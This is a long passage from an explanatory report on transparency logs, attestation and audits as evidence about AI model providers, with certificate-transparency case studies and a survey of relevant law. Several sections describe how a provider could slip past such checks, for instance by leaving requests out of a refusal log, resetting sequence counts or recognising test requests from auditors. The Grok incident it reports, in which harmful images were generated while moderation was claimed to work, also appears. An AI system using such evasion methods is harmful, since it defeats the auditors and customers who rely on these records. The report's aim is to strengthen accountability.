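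A salted hash like $c$ may not settle the legal question. The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which nobody could reverse even with unlimited computing power. But with enough computing power, the creator of such a commitment could open it to a different text, which makes it less durable as evidence. The law firm Slaughter and May complains in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the guidelines still don't explain when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. That question had become more pressing in 2025, when the EU's highest court held that data with the names removed may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

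A log of software releases mostly avoids all this, since its entries describe programs. The difficulty starts when a provider logs individual answers.

### Publishing later, or to fewer people

A provider that can't publish a file today can log its hash and release the file later, as Apple does with its builds. But the file may be out of use before outsiders see it, and they depend on the provider to release it at all. If the provider misses the promised release date, anyone can see that the file is missing, but they can't reconstruct it from the hash. Depositing a copy with a third party when the hash is logged would reduce the risk that outsiders never get the file.

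Alternatively, the provider can show its secrets only to a regulator or to reviewers it has chosen. Google has done this for Private AI Compute. It publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle traffic, so outsiders can see that a program has changed but not how. NCC Group's consultants, who saw more, concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) that the design gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data if it decided to. Their detailed findings went to Google, and the public received a summary.

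Restricted access works for secrets that would lose their value if published, but only the chosen reviewers can check the evidence, so the public has to trust their competence and independence and accept the limits the company set on their work. GitHub offers a milder form of restricted access for software. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, evidence about public projects goes into Sigstore's public log, while private projects use a separate Sigstore system that GitHub runs.

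With zero-knowledge proofs, a provider can answer a question about a secret file without showing it. Brightwater could prove that its committed system prompt doesn't contain the name of any company on a given list. Proofs about a large model's calculations still take a lot of computation, but a system prompt is only a few pages long, so proofs about it take much less. However, auditors learn only the answer to the question they asked. A reviewer who reads the prompt might notice an instruction to recommend whichever supplier pays most, which a proof about a list of names would not reveal.

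### Does publishing code help attackers?

Providers also have a security reason to keep code and configurations private, because attackers can read what they publish. For example, NEAR AI's public configuration showed that a password was missing.

The usual reply is that publication also brings in people who report flaws. Meta gave this reason in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), where it promised to publish components of the system and pay outsiders for the bugs they found. At NEAR AI, volunteers had spotted the problem about three months before the break-in. Secrecy protects less than it seems to, because skilled people can reverse-engineer compiled programs, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's. It also doesn't protect customers from the provider, which already has the code.

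Publication helps only if somebody at the provider reads the reports and acts on them. Otherwise, it may well help attackers more than customers.

The reply is weaker for misuse filters and test questions. Unlike a good lock, which still works when a burglar knows its design, a filter that looks for certain phrases fails once people know the phrases. Bicakci makes a similar case for hiding scoring rules from grant applicants. Restricted review suits such material better than publication.

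Model weights are a harder case. Gloria Z asks whether weights and other proprietary parts can stay private without making an audit worthless. If a provider promises not to store prompts, it seems reasonable to show an auditor only the program that uses the weights, because the weights are just inputs to arithmetic and can't write to a disk unless a program lets them. But real serving software is complicated, and an auditor who sees only part of it may not be able to tell what it does. Hiding the weights is a bigger problem when the promise is about how the model behaves, because it takes away much of what an auditor would want to examine.

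### The cost of producing evidence

The largest technical overhead comes from running the model in a TEE. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same machine, using NVIDIA's B200 chips, with TEE protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that protection reduced performance by 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software.

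The gap comes mostly from communication between the CPU and the GPU, since protection barely slows the GPU's own calculations. The chips encrypt their connection, which adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU gives the GPU an instruction. One common serving program gave about 185 instructions for every step, where a step adds one token to each answer in progress. That is

$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

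With eight answers in progress, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it. Steps take longer when more answers are in progress, so the fixed delay matters less. Letting the GPU replay recorded instructions removes most of the delay. Another program lost 34 to 39 per cent because it waited for each token to return to the CPU before starting the next step. A patched version, tested on a different model, lost about 1 per cent.

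Patches can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. A model with 229 billion weights ran 3.6 per cent slower on eight GPUs but only 1.5 per cent slower on four, which exchange less data. The slowdown is greater for short answers, at about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt, and that delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

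Other tests give similar figures for tuned systems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100, and they shrank as the workload grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

| Test | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, serving | H100 | 4 to 8% |
| *OpenPcc*, serving a small model | One H100 | 3.8% (median) |
| Asad and Grunseid, serving, tuned software | One to eight B200s | 1 to 3% |
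| Asad and Grunseid, serving, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13% |

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation itself takes. In the *OpenPcc* prototype, it took about two seconds, but the client can reuse the result for five minutes. If one steady user makes about 200 requests in that time, attestation adds an average of about 10 milliseconds to each.

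If Brightwater needs 1,000 GPUs without protection and rents them for $3 an hour each, a 3 per cent loss means renting about 31 more for the same output, at a cost of roughly $800,000 a year. A 35 per cent loss means renting 538 more, for about $14 million a year. At that scale, the savings from tuning the software would quickly cover the cost of the engineers who do it.

### The cost of running a log

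Publishing the evidence costs far less. Valsorda writes in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that Geomys runs a log for web certificates for $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. According to figures updated in June 2026, this requires a single server, 1 to 3 terabytes of storage, and 400 to 800 megabits per second of outgoing traffic. One person working office hours can probably keep it running, because browser makers require only 99 per cent uptime, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime in three months.

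Logs cost less to run than they used to. The newer fixed-file design cuts bandwidth by almost 80 per cent, according to Valsorda. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt also found the design more efficient and easier to run in a year-long trial. Operators still have to be careful with storage. They can't simply restore last night's backup after a failure, because the log has since signed promises about entries that the backup lacks.

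Such a log handles up to two billion certificates in a six-month section. Brightwater's list of software releases would be tiny by comparison, and the company could use an existing log instead of running its own. Sigstore's public log has an on-call team and a target of 99.5 per cent availability. Valsorda added a log to a small key server in under 500 lines of code.

### Logging a billion answers a day

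Costs rise if a provider logs every answer. Assume that Brightwater serves a billion answers a day and logs one 32-byte commitment for each:

$$10^9 \times 32\ \text{bytes} = 32\ \text{GB a day}$$

That is about 11.7 terabytes a year, before labels or signatures, and more than 11,000 new entries every second. A large company could manage it, but few volunteers would want to keep a full copy.

Brightwater can log batches instead. Every hour, it builds a separate Merkle tree from that hour's commitments and puts only the root in the public log. The log grows by 24 entries a day, or 768 bytes of hashes. Each hour has about 41.7 million answers, and

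$$\log_2(41{,}700{,}000) \approx 25.3$$

so a receipt needs up to 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, to link one answer to its hourly root. The clinic also needs a proof that the root is in the public log. After a year the log has 8,760 entries, which adds up to 14 hashes, for a total of 1,280 bytes.

Batching increases the total amount of data. A billion receipts of 832 bytes come to 832 gigabytes a day, far more than the original 32 gigabytes. But each customer stores only their own receipts, and a monitor can copy the whole public log in a moment.

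The clinic gives up some protection in return. It may have to wait an hour for its proof, and until then it has only Brightwater's signed promise to include the answer. If Brightwater leaves the answer out, the clinic can show the promise and demand a proof that Brightwater can't supply, but a customer who never asks for the proof won't notice the omission. If Brightwater then deletes the hourly tree, customers who didn't collect their receipts can't get them later.

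Batching also prevents outsiders from counting entries. Brightwater could put three different records of the same answer into one batch and later reveal whichever suits it. In an unbatched log, a monitor would at least see more entries than the number of answers Brightwater claims to have served. Numbering the requests and including the number in each commitment would let an auditor look for duplicates, but only if Brightwater gave the auditor the whole batch.

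Batching improves privacy by hiding the timing of individual requests, but the length of the receipts still shows roughly how busy the service was. A receipt with 26 hashes means the service gave between 34 and 67 million answers in that hour, unless Brightwater pads the tree with dummy entries.

### Who pays for checking?

Labor is the main expense in checking. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on that audit. For Google's Private AI Compute, Anderson and colleagues report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days, including 15 person-days on the public summary. Neither report gives a price. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the WhatsApp work would cost about $120,000 and the Google work $200,000, or 12 to 20 times the annual cost of Geomys's log.

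A review covers only the version the reviewers saw. If Brightwater releases a new build every week and a reviewer needs two days to examine the changes, the updates add 104 days of review a year, or $208,000 at the same rate.

Reproducible builds save some of this labour, because a computer can match each program to its source. But engineers first have to fix the exact version of every compiler and library and remove anything that varies between builds. Gloria Z notes that most software doesn't meet this standard. Many developers instead let a trusted service such as GitHub build the program and sign a statement about it, which is less work for them but requires outsiders to trust that service.

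The provider usually pays for its own audit, so it also chooses the auditor and the scope. Foundations pay for some shared tools. For example, the Open Source Security Foundation funded work on software that watches Sigstore's log for misuse of a developer's identity (Trail of Bits, *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, 2025). Running a log for others earns nothing directly. De Greef told a prospective operator that the only business case is some good publicity (*I'd like to explore running a Sunlight CT server*, 2025).

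Small providers can afford the log and can rent GPUs that support TEEs, as Tinfoil does. Code review is harder to afford, because its price depends on the code and hardly at all on the number of customers. A $120,000 audit takes 12 per cent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $1 million, but about 0.01 per cent from one that earns $1 billion.

Small providers could split the cost of an audit by running the same open-source server. If ten did so, each would pay $12,000. A provider that keeps its code secret can't do this. Even with shared code, each provider would still need someone to check its settings, as the break-in at NEAR AI showed.

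## Have public logs held certificate issuers and software publishers to account?

Paying for logs and reviewers makes sense only if somebody acts on the findings. Web certificates offer the longest record of whether this happens, because Chrome began requiring issuers to log some of them in 2015. Log entries helped end Symantec's certificate business but played little visible part in the case against Entrust. Wrongly issued certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses were also in the logs for about a year and a half before anyone reported them.

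### DigiNotar

In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. SecurityWeek reports that they controlled all eight of its certificate servers, issued 531 fraudulent certificates for names including Google, Microsoft and MI6, and altered log files to hide their activity. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, DigiNotar did not know which certificates it had issued because parts of its logs were gone.

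DigiNotar cancelled the false certificates it found but missed one for Google's sites, which let an attacker pose as Google and read people's email. Between 4 and 29 August, 300,000 internet addresses checked whether that certificate was valid, and more than 99 per cent of them were in Iran. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year. The fraud came to light because one Chrome user saw an odd warning and reported it on a Google message board. It had gone undetected for nearly two months, according to Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011).

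Google had no public list to search for certificates issued in its name, and the intruders had been able to tamper with DigiNotar's private records. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that the breach led to Certificate Transparency. If browsers had already refused unlogged certificates, the attackers would have had to publish the false Google certificate before using it.

Browsers introduced that rule gradually. Chrome started in January 2015 with extended validation certificates, for which the issuer also checks the legal identity of the site's owner. Treitz found that by 2026 Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforced logging. Issuers complied, and *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) cites research confirming that all major issuers submit their certificates to at least one log.

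### Symantec

Within months, Chrome's first logging rule led Google to discover a draft certificate for google.com that it had neither requested nor authorised. Symantec had issued the certificate, which was valid for one day, in an internal test on 14 September 2015. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced four days later, in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, that Google had found it in the logs.

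Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more within a few minutes, using only the logs. Google passed these certificates to the other organisations that decide which issuers software should trust, so that they could verify the finding. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google had therefore used the logs to discover the fault and to show that Symantec's account of it was incomplete. Sleevi thought that logging ordinary certificates as well might have revealed the problem sooner, and Google required Symantec to log all certificates from 1 June 2016.

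In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher who owned none of the domains involved, reported more suspicious certificates from the logs. The report, preserved in Mozilla's bug-tracker entry *Symantec*, lists four certificates for example.com from July 2016, which the domain's owner confirmed it had not authorised. Two others each covered eleven domains, from test.com to test11.com, most of which had unrelated owners. Some certificates named an organisation called "test" in a place called "test", in Korea. The report linked to the certificates so readers could examine them.

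Symantec's reply, *Issue T*, traced 127 certificates to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates on Symantec's behalf. Symantec's software had flagged the requests, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags. Symantec also explained that the latest audit could not have found the certificates because it covered July 2015 to June 2016, and CrossCert had issued all 127 either before June 2012 or after June 2016.

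The logs provided only part of the evidence against Symantec. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists more than a dozen confirmed problems. Google and Ayer found two of them in the logs, and audits or Symantec itself revealed many of the others.

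Google planned for Chrome to reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and nearly all the rest starting that October. Compulsory logging for Symantec began in June 2016, so Chrome would first reject the certificates for which outsiders had no complete list. That is a plausible reason for the cut-off, though Google didn't give it in its announcement. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

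### Entrust

The case against Entrust, another large issuer, rested on public incident reports rather than log entries. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, as shown by those reports. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, also describes persistent problems going back to 2020. Google's announcement doesn't mention any certificate found in a log. Log entries may well have prompted some of the reports, but Google's complaint was mainly about how Entrust had responded to its mistakes.

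The logs did help Google carry out the penalty. Chrome would keep accepting Entrust's existing certificates but use the logs' timestamps to reject any issued after 11 November 2024. An issuer could backdate the start date it writes on a certificate, but it would need the log operator's help to backdate the log's timestamp.

### The certificates nobody noticed

Cloudflare's service at 1.1.1.1 translates website names into numeric addresses. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Someone with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina, if they could intercept the device's traffic. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone did.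 Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare can't verify this.

Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it operates certificate logs and sells a service that alerts customers to certificates for their domains. It gives three reasons for its failure:

- Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numeric addresses.
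- Cloudflare has so many names and certificates that its staff couldn't keep up with manual reviews, and it hadn't built adequate filters.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all of its own domains.

Fina had cancelled several of the certificates within minutes of issuing them, but three were still valid on 1 September 2025, when someone raised the issue on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then misjudged two reports sent through its official security reporting channel. Its staff took up the case on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, and Fina had cancelled them all by the next morning.

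Outsiders found the fault through the logs, but about eighteen months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare says even that was lucky. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, though Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so many of them would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

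### How much do monitoring services miss?

The logs received about 15 million new records a day in 2022, and most domain owners rely on a monitoring service instead of reading them. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) tested such services on 6,000 randomly chosen domains. The results omitted between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of the certificates.

Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, one of the services tested, disputes this. Kimura (2023, *Reliability of Monitors*) asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem. Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results and had counted certificates that browsers wouldn't accept. Ayer said they couldn't name one properly logged certificate that Cert Spotter had missed.

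A later test partly supports Ayer. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed six services for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. Every service at some point failed to return some of these certificates, from 8.4 per cent for crt.sh to 65.7 per cent for Facebook's service. crt.sh and Cert Spotter eventually returned all of them, but Entrust's service never returned 54 per cent of them, mostly because it stopped at 5,000 results.

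Delays matter too, because an attacker may need a certificate for only a few days. Nearly all the late certificates appeared within two days at Cert Spotter, six at crt.sh and fifteen at Censys. Attackers could also have exploited some gaps deliberately. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from it by writing a domain as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

These figures are several years old, and some of the services have since fixed bugs that the researchers reported. The figures suggest that a customer who picks a good service will usually learn of a false certificate, though perhaps not before somebody has used it.

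### Software packages

The Go checksum database, which records a hash for each version of a package in the Go programming language, requires very little effort from programmers or publishers. When a programmer downloads a package that is new to a project, the standard Go tool by default compares its hash with the one in the database and stops if they differ. Programmers can switch this check off. Publishers of public packages don't have to sign anything, because the database adds a version's hash when somebody first requests it.

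Anyone can also check the database itself. Transparency.dev offers a program that copies the whole log, keeps checking for new entries, and searches for any version with two different hashes. It is hard to measure how much fraud this has prevented, because a publisher who knows that a swapped package would fail the check has little reason to swap one.

Sigstore depends much more on choice, because publishers decide whether to sign their software and users decide whether to check the signature. Its developers created it after the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. Experience with older kinds of signature suggests that most publishers and users won't bother. Very few publishers used Hugging Face's optional scheme. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python packages, dropped optional signatures because few publishers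 used them and nobody could verify many of the signatures it had. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, instead requires a signature before it publishes a package.

Sigstore makes signing easier, but a developer who never looks at the log won't find out that a thief has signed a package in their name. Blauzvern's 2026 talk, *The Architecture of Accountability*, lists Sigstore and the Go database among the working examples of software logs, and logging by more package registries as future work. It gives no figures for how many developers or users check the entries. Signing rates would be a poor substitute, since a logged signature doesn't protect people who ignore the log.

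### What made the difference?

| Case | How people found the fault | What the logs contributed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A Chrome user reported a warning | No public logs existed | The owner closed the company |
| Symantec, 2015 | Google found a certificate in the logs | Exposed the fault and showed that Symantec's count was too low | Google made Symantec log everything |
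| Symantec, 2017 | Ayer searched the logs | Exposed the fault; the later investigation uncovered the wider failings | Browsers withdrew trust |
| Entrust, 2024 | Google cited public incident reports | Supplied reliable dates for the cut-off | Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates |
| Fina, 2025 | Outsiders noticed entries in the logs | Exposed the fault, about eighteen months late | Microsoft blocked the certificates, and Fina cancelled them |

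A model from Blauzvern's talk helps explain these differences. Somebody makes a claim, a "believer" acts on it, a "verifier" can tell whether it is true, and an "arbiter" deals with false claims. For a web certificate, the browser is the believer, the domain owner is the verifier, and the browser maker is the arbiter. The cases suggest that logs hold claimants to account only if the believer rejects unlogged claims, the verifier checks the log soon enough and can recognise a false entry, and the arbiter can impose a serious penalty.

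The main browsers reject unlogged certificates, making them almost useless to a public website, so issuers have little choice about logging. Few AI services face similar pressure. Apple's devices and the WhatsApp app refuse to send data to unlogged software, but in both cases the company that runs the service also writes the client. Google could be strict with Symantec because Symantec was a separate company, whereas Apple would have to enforce the rules against itself.

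Businesses that buy access to a model usually connect through their own software rather than a common client. Tinfoil supplies a client that checks its log, but customers have to choose to use it. A gateway such as OpenRouter could require logged evidence from every company that hosts models for it. This is probably the nearest equivalent to a browser's rule, but it wouldn't affect customers who buy directly from a provider.

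The browser makers also had the advantage that certificates are interchangeable. A website that lost its Symantec certificate could buy another that worked just as well. But if a gateway refused to carry a leading model, its customers might leave the gateway rather than use another model.

Google knew at once that it had not requested the google.com certificate that Symantec issued. The clinic in the Brightwater example can't judge an entry about a closed model so easily. Ayer's report shows, however, that a stranger can sometimes recognise a false entry because it makes no sense. In the Go database, even a program can find a contradiction, because the recorded claim is so narrow.

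AI logs could use the same idea. If Brightwater had to log exactly one hash of the weights for each named version of its model, anyone could spot a version with two. If it also logged which program each version runs on, anyone could spot an attestation with a different measurement. These checks would still miss a false claim that Brightwater made consistently. Some claims also can't be checked as stated. Blauzvern jokes that nobody could verify the claim that one text editor is better than another, and the claim that a model is safe is similarly hard to verify until someone specifies a test.

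**Timely monitoring.** Google announced the 2015 certificate four days after Symantec issued it, but Ayer reported the example.com certificates six months after they were issued. AI logs are easier to monitor quickly because they would list only a few software releases, not the volume of records that overwhelmed Cloudflare. But if Brightwater ran a special build for one afternoon to copy the law firm's prompts, a monitor that found the entry the next morning would be too late to protect them.

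Clients could accept a new build only after it had been in the log for, say, two days. That would give monitors time to object, if they could already read the code. The delay would achieve little for Apple's service, because Apple may publish a build up to 90 days after logging it. Urgent security fixes would also need an exception, which a dishonest provider could abuse.

Treitz treats punishment as separate from the protocol, which supplies only the evidence. Browser makers could credibly punish certificate issuers because they control access to browser users, and they could phase in the penalty to spare websites. The penalty didn't always put an issuer out of business. According to Cloudflare, Entrust arranged to keep supplying its customers through another issuer, SSL.com. Fina had less to lose because most browsers didn't trust it by default.

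Among AI companies, small hosts that depend on a gateway are the most vulnerable to being cut off from customers. Phala lost most of its traffic when OpenRouter dropped it. No single intermediary could do this to a large developer that sells directly to millions of customers, so a false entry in its log would do it little harm unless many customers left or someone with legal power pursued the case.

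## What would make a logged record count against a model provider?

If Brightwater leaves a statement out of the log, nobody can penalise it for a false entry. An inclusion proof shows only that Brightwater entered a particular statement, and no proof can show that it entered everything it should have.

Client enforcement stops a provider from leaving software releases out of its log. Phones refuse to use a build of Private Cloud Compute that isn't in Apple's log, so Apple can't leave one out. But this works only because the phone's owner benefits from the check. If the log is supposed to record dangerous requests and what the model did with them, the users who matter most don't benefit from the check, because someone who wants a forbidden image will accept it without a log entry.

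### One outcome for every request

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for logging such requests. It responds to a January 2026 incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. By Kamimura's account, Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check whether Grok was refusing anything.

The format uses signed statements of the kind that SCITT, the IETF's general logging design, can hold. When a request arrives, the AI system must create an "attempt" record, with a hash of the prompt, before any safety check begins. Afterwards it creates one outcome record that points back to the attempt: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. An auditor then checks that

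$$\text{attempts} = \text{refusals} + \text{answers} + \text{errors}$$

and that each attempt has exactly one outcome. Say Brightwater logs 1,000 attempts in an hour, with 40 refusals, 954 answers and 5 errors. The outcomes add up to 999, so one request is still in progress or Brightwater has failed to log what happened to it.

If Brightwater never logs the attempt either, both sides of the equation fall by one and the auditor sees nothing wrong. Kamimura acknowledges this. An earlier version of the draft stated that the early record "prevents" selective logging, but the October version instead describes what an auditor could detect.

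The format has other gaps. The hash of a generated answer is optional, so a person who finds a harmful image online may have nothing to match it against. Even if the hash was logged, it would no longer match once a website compressed the image. The prompt hash includes no random number, so strangers can test guesses about what somebody asked. Kamimura suggests limiting access to the records and deleting them after a time, but a public append-only log can do neither. A logged refusal shows only that the provider claimed to refuse at a certain time, and the provider could have sent the image anyway.

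The draft has no official standing. The IETF lists the current version, dated 24 October 2026, as an individual submission outside its publication streams. That version expires on 27 April 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. Kamimura's organisation has published a proof of concept but knows of no outside implementation. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a bundle of these records as evidence.

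### Looking for missing entries

Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. Suppose Brightwater's server runs inside a TEE, gives each request the next number, and puts that number in the customer's signed receipt. The clinic holds receipts 7,041 and 7,043. If the log has no entry for 7,042, an auditor knows that a request is missing but not who sent it. If the law firm holds receipt 7,042, it can prove that the log omits its request.

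The server loses its protected memory when it restarts, so the program has to store its count elsewhere, and Brightwater could replace the stored count with an older one. Two customers might then receive the same number. Publishing the latest count every few minutes would limit how far back Brightwater could set it. Brightwater could also send some requests to a second server that doesn't keep a count, and only customers whose software checks attestations would notice.

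An auditor can look for omissions by posing as an ordinary customer, sending test requests and searching the log for them. If Brightwater leaves out 5 per cent of requests at random, 60 test requests have about a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one. This would be a reasonable way to check a log of refusals, since the auditor can send the kinds of request that a provider would most like to leave out. The method fails if Brightwater recognises the auditor. It also can't detect missing requests that didn't come from customers, such as the thirty-nine safety tests that Brightwater ran in private before logging the fortieth.

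### Who reads the entries?

NEAR AI's customers had an unusually diligent reviewer in teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service. Miller reports that teemoon has published a review of each of the dozens of software images NEAR AI has released since July. In August, teemoon noted that the control routes of the model-serving program had no password. In September, it noted that only NEAR AI's own proxy stood between those routes and outside requests. In its account of the incident, teemoon concedes that its audits had "recorded the open door", but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined in November.

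The reviewers of Venice, a service that resells private inference, did worse. Volunteers had reviewed the code that let Venice's server replace the key for encrypting answers four times since March, and they missed the problem each time. Miller did one of those reviews. A researcher known as KTibow, who traces which companies really serve the models that resellers offer, found the problem in November.

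The failures call for different remedies. In Venice's case, it helped to have someone else check. NEAR AI's password was still missing even though the warning was already public. A warning like that would count for more if teemoon signed it and logged it under the same label as the software image. NEAR AI's users could then set their software to refuse any image with an unanswered serious warning. A dated warning could also matter in a lawsuit because it helps show that the company could have known about the danger, but the customer would still have to show that the company saw it.

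Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of dstack, which NEAR AI's and Phala's services run on. Miller also knows of no private inference provider in this group with a bug bounty that covers the service. So a volunteer who finds a serious flaw gets little beyond credit, while an attacker can sell what the flaw exposes.

AI could make it affordable to review every release, which is expensive with human consultants. A model could read each new build on the day it enters the log, and reviewers could run several models with different instructions so that they don't all miss the same flaw. But Miller attributes the recent trouble at inference providers partly to AI-assisted attacks, and attackers can use the same tools to look for flaws in the same public code.

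### What the law requires

A reader who finds a false entry needs someone with the power to act on it. Several laws require AI developers to keep or publish records, but none requires a transparency log.

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logging. High-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs are private, and the Act doesn't require that outsiders be able to detect changes to them.

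Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. A log would help the Commission show that a document it received in 2027 differs from the one the provider had in 2026.

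| Law | What a developer must produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | The provider and the system's users; authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; a summary of training data | The AI Office on request; the public gets the summary |
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | The public gets the framework; the state gets the reports |
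| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public gets the framework; the state gets the reports |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Independent auditors |

California's SB 53 comes closest to penalising a false log entry. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published frameworks. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer whose careful safety test turned out to be wrong would probably not be penalised.

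SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they keep the full text for five years. If Brightwater recorded a commitment to the full text in a transparency log on the day it published the redacted version, the state's attorney general could later confirm that the copy in Brightwater's files was the original.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor in 2028 will need to know what a company was running months earlier, and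 will rely mainly on the company's own files unless somebody else holds a dated record.

### Contracts, advertising and courts

The clinic could use its contract to hold Brightwater to account without waiting for a regulator. The contract could require Brightwater to use only software whose measurement is in a named log, to keep the files behind each entry for ten years, and to pay a fixed sum if a machine presents a measurement that isn't in the log. The fixed sum matters because the clinic would struggle to prove what a leaked prompt had cost it. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a hospital chain or a gateway such as OpenRouter might.

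Consumer-protection law covers people who can't negotiate terms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that matter to customers' decisions, without proving that the company meant to deceive. If Brightwater advertises that its service provably stores no prompts, but the program it logged stores them, the log provides most of the evidence the agency needs. A log entry that only software reads would be a weaker basis for a case, because no customer relied on its wording.

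In court, the clinic must show that a log entry is authentic, and the court must separately decide how much it proves. US federal rules allow a qualified person to certify an electronic record in writing, and the rules' official notes mention matching hashes as a way to authenticate a copy. American courts generally let a party use its opponent's statements against that opponent, so the clinic could rely on what Brightwater had signed. Brightwater would find it harder to use its own entries in its defence.

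EU law presumes that the entries in a "qualified electronic ledger" are intact and in the right order, but a ledger qualifies only if a supervised trust service provider runs it. Other logs can still be evidence, and the judge decides how much weight to give them.

Under these rules, a precise signed claim exposes Brightwater to a lawsuit much more than a vague claim or silence does. If the law punishes false entries but doesn't require providers to log anything, cautious lawyers will advise them to log as little as possible. A regulator or large customer that wants useful entries therefore has to specify which claims a provider must log.

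### Disclosure that changes nothing

Specifying the claims is hard too. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require AI companies to describe their training data and identifies three mistaken assumptions behind those laws.

One condition is that the required disclosure serves the stated purpose. The paper calls a failure to do so a specification gap. For example, a law may aim to protect people's personal data but require only a general statement about whether a dataset contains any. A person who wants to know whether their own medical letter is included needs to be able to search the dataset for it.

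Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because they can require a company to disclose more than anyone can check. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it, so questioning the finished model reveals little about its training data. Checking that a list of sources is complete is especially hard because an investigator has to guess what might be missing. Insiders, such as data workers and vendors, are the most likely to know.

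Finally, the impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people don't understand or use legally required disclosures. They also cite a warning that disclosure can give the illusion of change.

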